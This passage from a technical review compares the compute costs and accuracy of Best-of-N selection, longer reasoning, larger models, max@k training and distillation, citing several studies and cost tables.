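Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with values of N up to 256. For Qwen3.5-4B with a weak reward model, any selection reduced accuracy, and Best-of-256 lowered it by 1.5 points. Choosing the N with the highest estimated quality lowered accuracy by 0.82 points on average and did harm in 73% of trials. The cautious version lowered it by 0.19 points and did harm in 14%. With Gemma-2-2B and a better reward model, Best-of-256 raised accuracy by 23.7 points, and the cautious version raised it by 20.6.

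The paper doesn't report how much computation the method saves, though replacing Best-of-256 with a single answer would save a great deal. The method also needs computation of its own. For the experiment's 3,973 logged prompts, considering N up to 256 would require at least a million extra answers, or about 1,100 GPU-hours at the example's rate. Considering N up to 16 would take about 66 GPU-hours. Large values of N are also hard to evaluate because few logged answers rank high enough to count. At N = 256, the 3,973 records carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

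The method optimizes for quality without accounting for the compute required. A developer who wants to limit compute could subtract a penalty for the compute each N uses from its estimated benefit before choosing N.

### Spending the same budget on longer reasoning

A developer could instead use the extra computation on one longer answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared the two approaches on three small reasoning models with a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens. Sampling several independent chains of reasoning gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly prompting the model to continue a single chain, and continuing for too long could lower accuracy. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the weakness of sequential attempts to a lack of exploration, because a model that has seen its earlier solution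 is less likely to try something different.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with many dependent steps. It sampled answers without reasoning from Gemma3 models, using as many tokens in total as the same models used when they reasoned, and took a majority vote. The vote helped only slightly, and did much worse than either reasoning or a larger model that didn't reason.

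These results are compatible because the first experiment pushed models to continue after they would normally have stopped, while the last one removed their reasoning altogether. Together they suggest letting the model finish its reasoning and using any remaining compute to draw more samples. Neither experiment tested selection by a reward model trained on human preferences, so this advice is less certain for open-ended requests.

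### Spending it on a larger model

Yang and colleagues compared five cheap models with the much more expensive Claude Opus 5.5, counting the dollar cost of every call, including the judge's. The cheap models could answer once, sample several answers or revise their work, while Opus answered once.

| Task and method | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
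| Mathematics: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and a judge | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Mathematics: Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |
| Programming: GPT-OSS-120B, one answer | 91% | $0.025 |
| Programming: GPT-OSS-120B, better of two on the public examples | 97% | $0.052 |
| Programming: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 99% | $0.013 |
| Programming: Opus 5.5, one answer | 93% | $0.028 |

In mathematics, repeated sampling made Flash more accurate, but Opus was still more accurate and cost less than sampling Flash repeatedly. Flash costs about one seventeenth as much as Opus per output token, but its answers cost half as much, which implies that it used about eight times as many tokens. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, three Flash answers and a judge cost $0.088, which is less than Opus, but their accuracy was still lower. In programming, a single answer from Flash was the best choice. Opus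 scored 93%, partly because a software library was missing, and its score rose to 99% once the team supplied it.

Given the same three programs for each task, the model acting as judge returned a correct one in 376 of 500 cases. Using the public examples to choose gave 453 correct programs and cut costs by 12% to 49%. Most of the judge's losses came from failing to return a usable choice, and keeping the first program in those cases raised its total to 437.

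Selection was less useful for tasks that change their environment, such as sending messages through an app, because the model can't discard a bad attempt and start again. The cheap models could compare plans before acting, but this didn't raise their average success rate.

The study drew at most three answers per task, so it doesn't show whether Best-of-16 from a cheap model could match a more expensive one. In mathematics, though, 16 answers from Flash would cost about $0.82 at the full price, eight times as much as one answer from Opus.

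Developers can plan for repeated sampling when they design a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises the compute for initial training and repeated sampling together, and finds that overtraining is then the best choice. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would be ideal if only training compute mattered. It helps because each sample from a smaller model takes less compute. However, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving data in and out of memory removed much of the apparent benefit of small models under Best-of-N.

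### What training costs

Max@k training requires at least k answers per prompt, but group methods such as GRPO often draw that many already. Walder and Karkhanis drew 16 for every k they tested, including k = 1, so their max@k runs generated no more answers per step than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Turning the rewards into max@k weights adds negligible computation.

Training for a larger k takes more compute. Training for best-of-64 would require eight times as many answers per prompt as Bagirov and colleagues drew, and they point out that this leaves room for fewer prompts in each batch. A developer can save memory by processing a batch in several pieces before updating the weights, but still has to generate all the answers. In theory, the amount of training data may also have to grow in proportion to k.

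Training Gemma2-2B for 1,000 steps took Walder and Karkhanis about four hours on 128 of Google's AI chips, or about 512 chip-hours. A few thousand steps would therefore take much less compute than the 10,000 GPU-hours in the example, though larger models and longer answers would increase the compute needed.

Distillation also takes compute to generate its training data. Drawing and scoring 16 answers for each of 100,000 prompts would take 1,760 GPU-hours at the example's rates, before any change to the weights. After distillation, the developer can stop running selection at inference.

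Max@k training still requires sampling several answers at inference, because its benefit depends on having them to choose from. It helps by improving the selected answer or by making a smaller N sufficient. If eight answers from the trained model were as good as 16 from the base policy, each request would save 0.0088 GPU-hours, and it would take about 1.1 million requests to offset a training run of 10,000 GPU-hours. For a developer who was going to run reinforcement learning anyway, choosing max@k adds almost no compute as long as k is no larger than the usual group size.

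The table compares the four views, using the example's prices and N = 16 where selection applies.

| View | Cost of training the policy | Cost per served answer (GPU-hours) | Judge at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | None | 16 generations and 16 scorings: 0.0176 | Required |
| Best-of-N distillation | One run, repeated when the reward changes | One generation: 0.001 | Not required |
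| Max@k training | One run with at least k answers per prompt, repeated when the reward changes | 16 generations and 16 scorings: 0.0176, or less if a smaller N is enough | Required |
| Single-answer training | One ordinary run, repeated when the reward changes | One generation: 0.001 | Required only if the developer adds selection |
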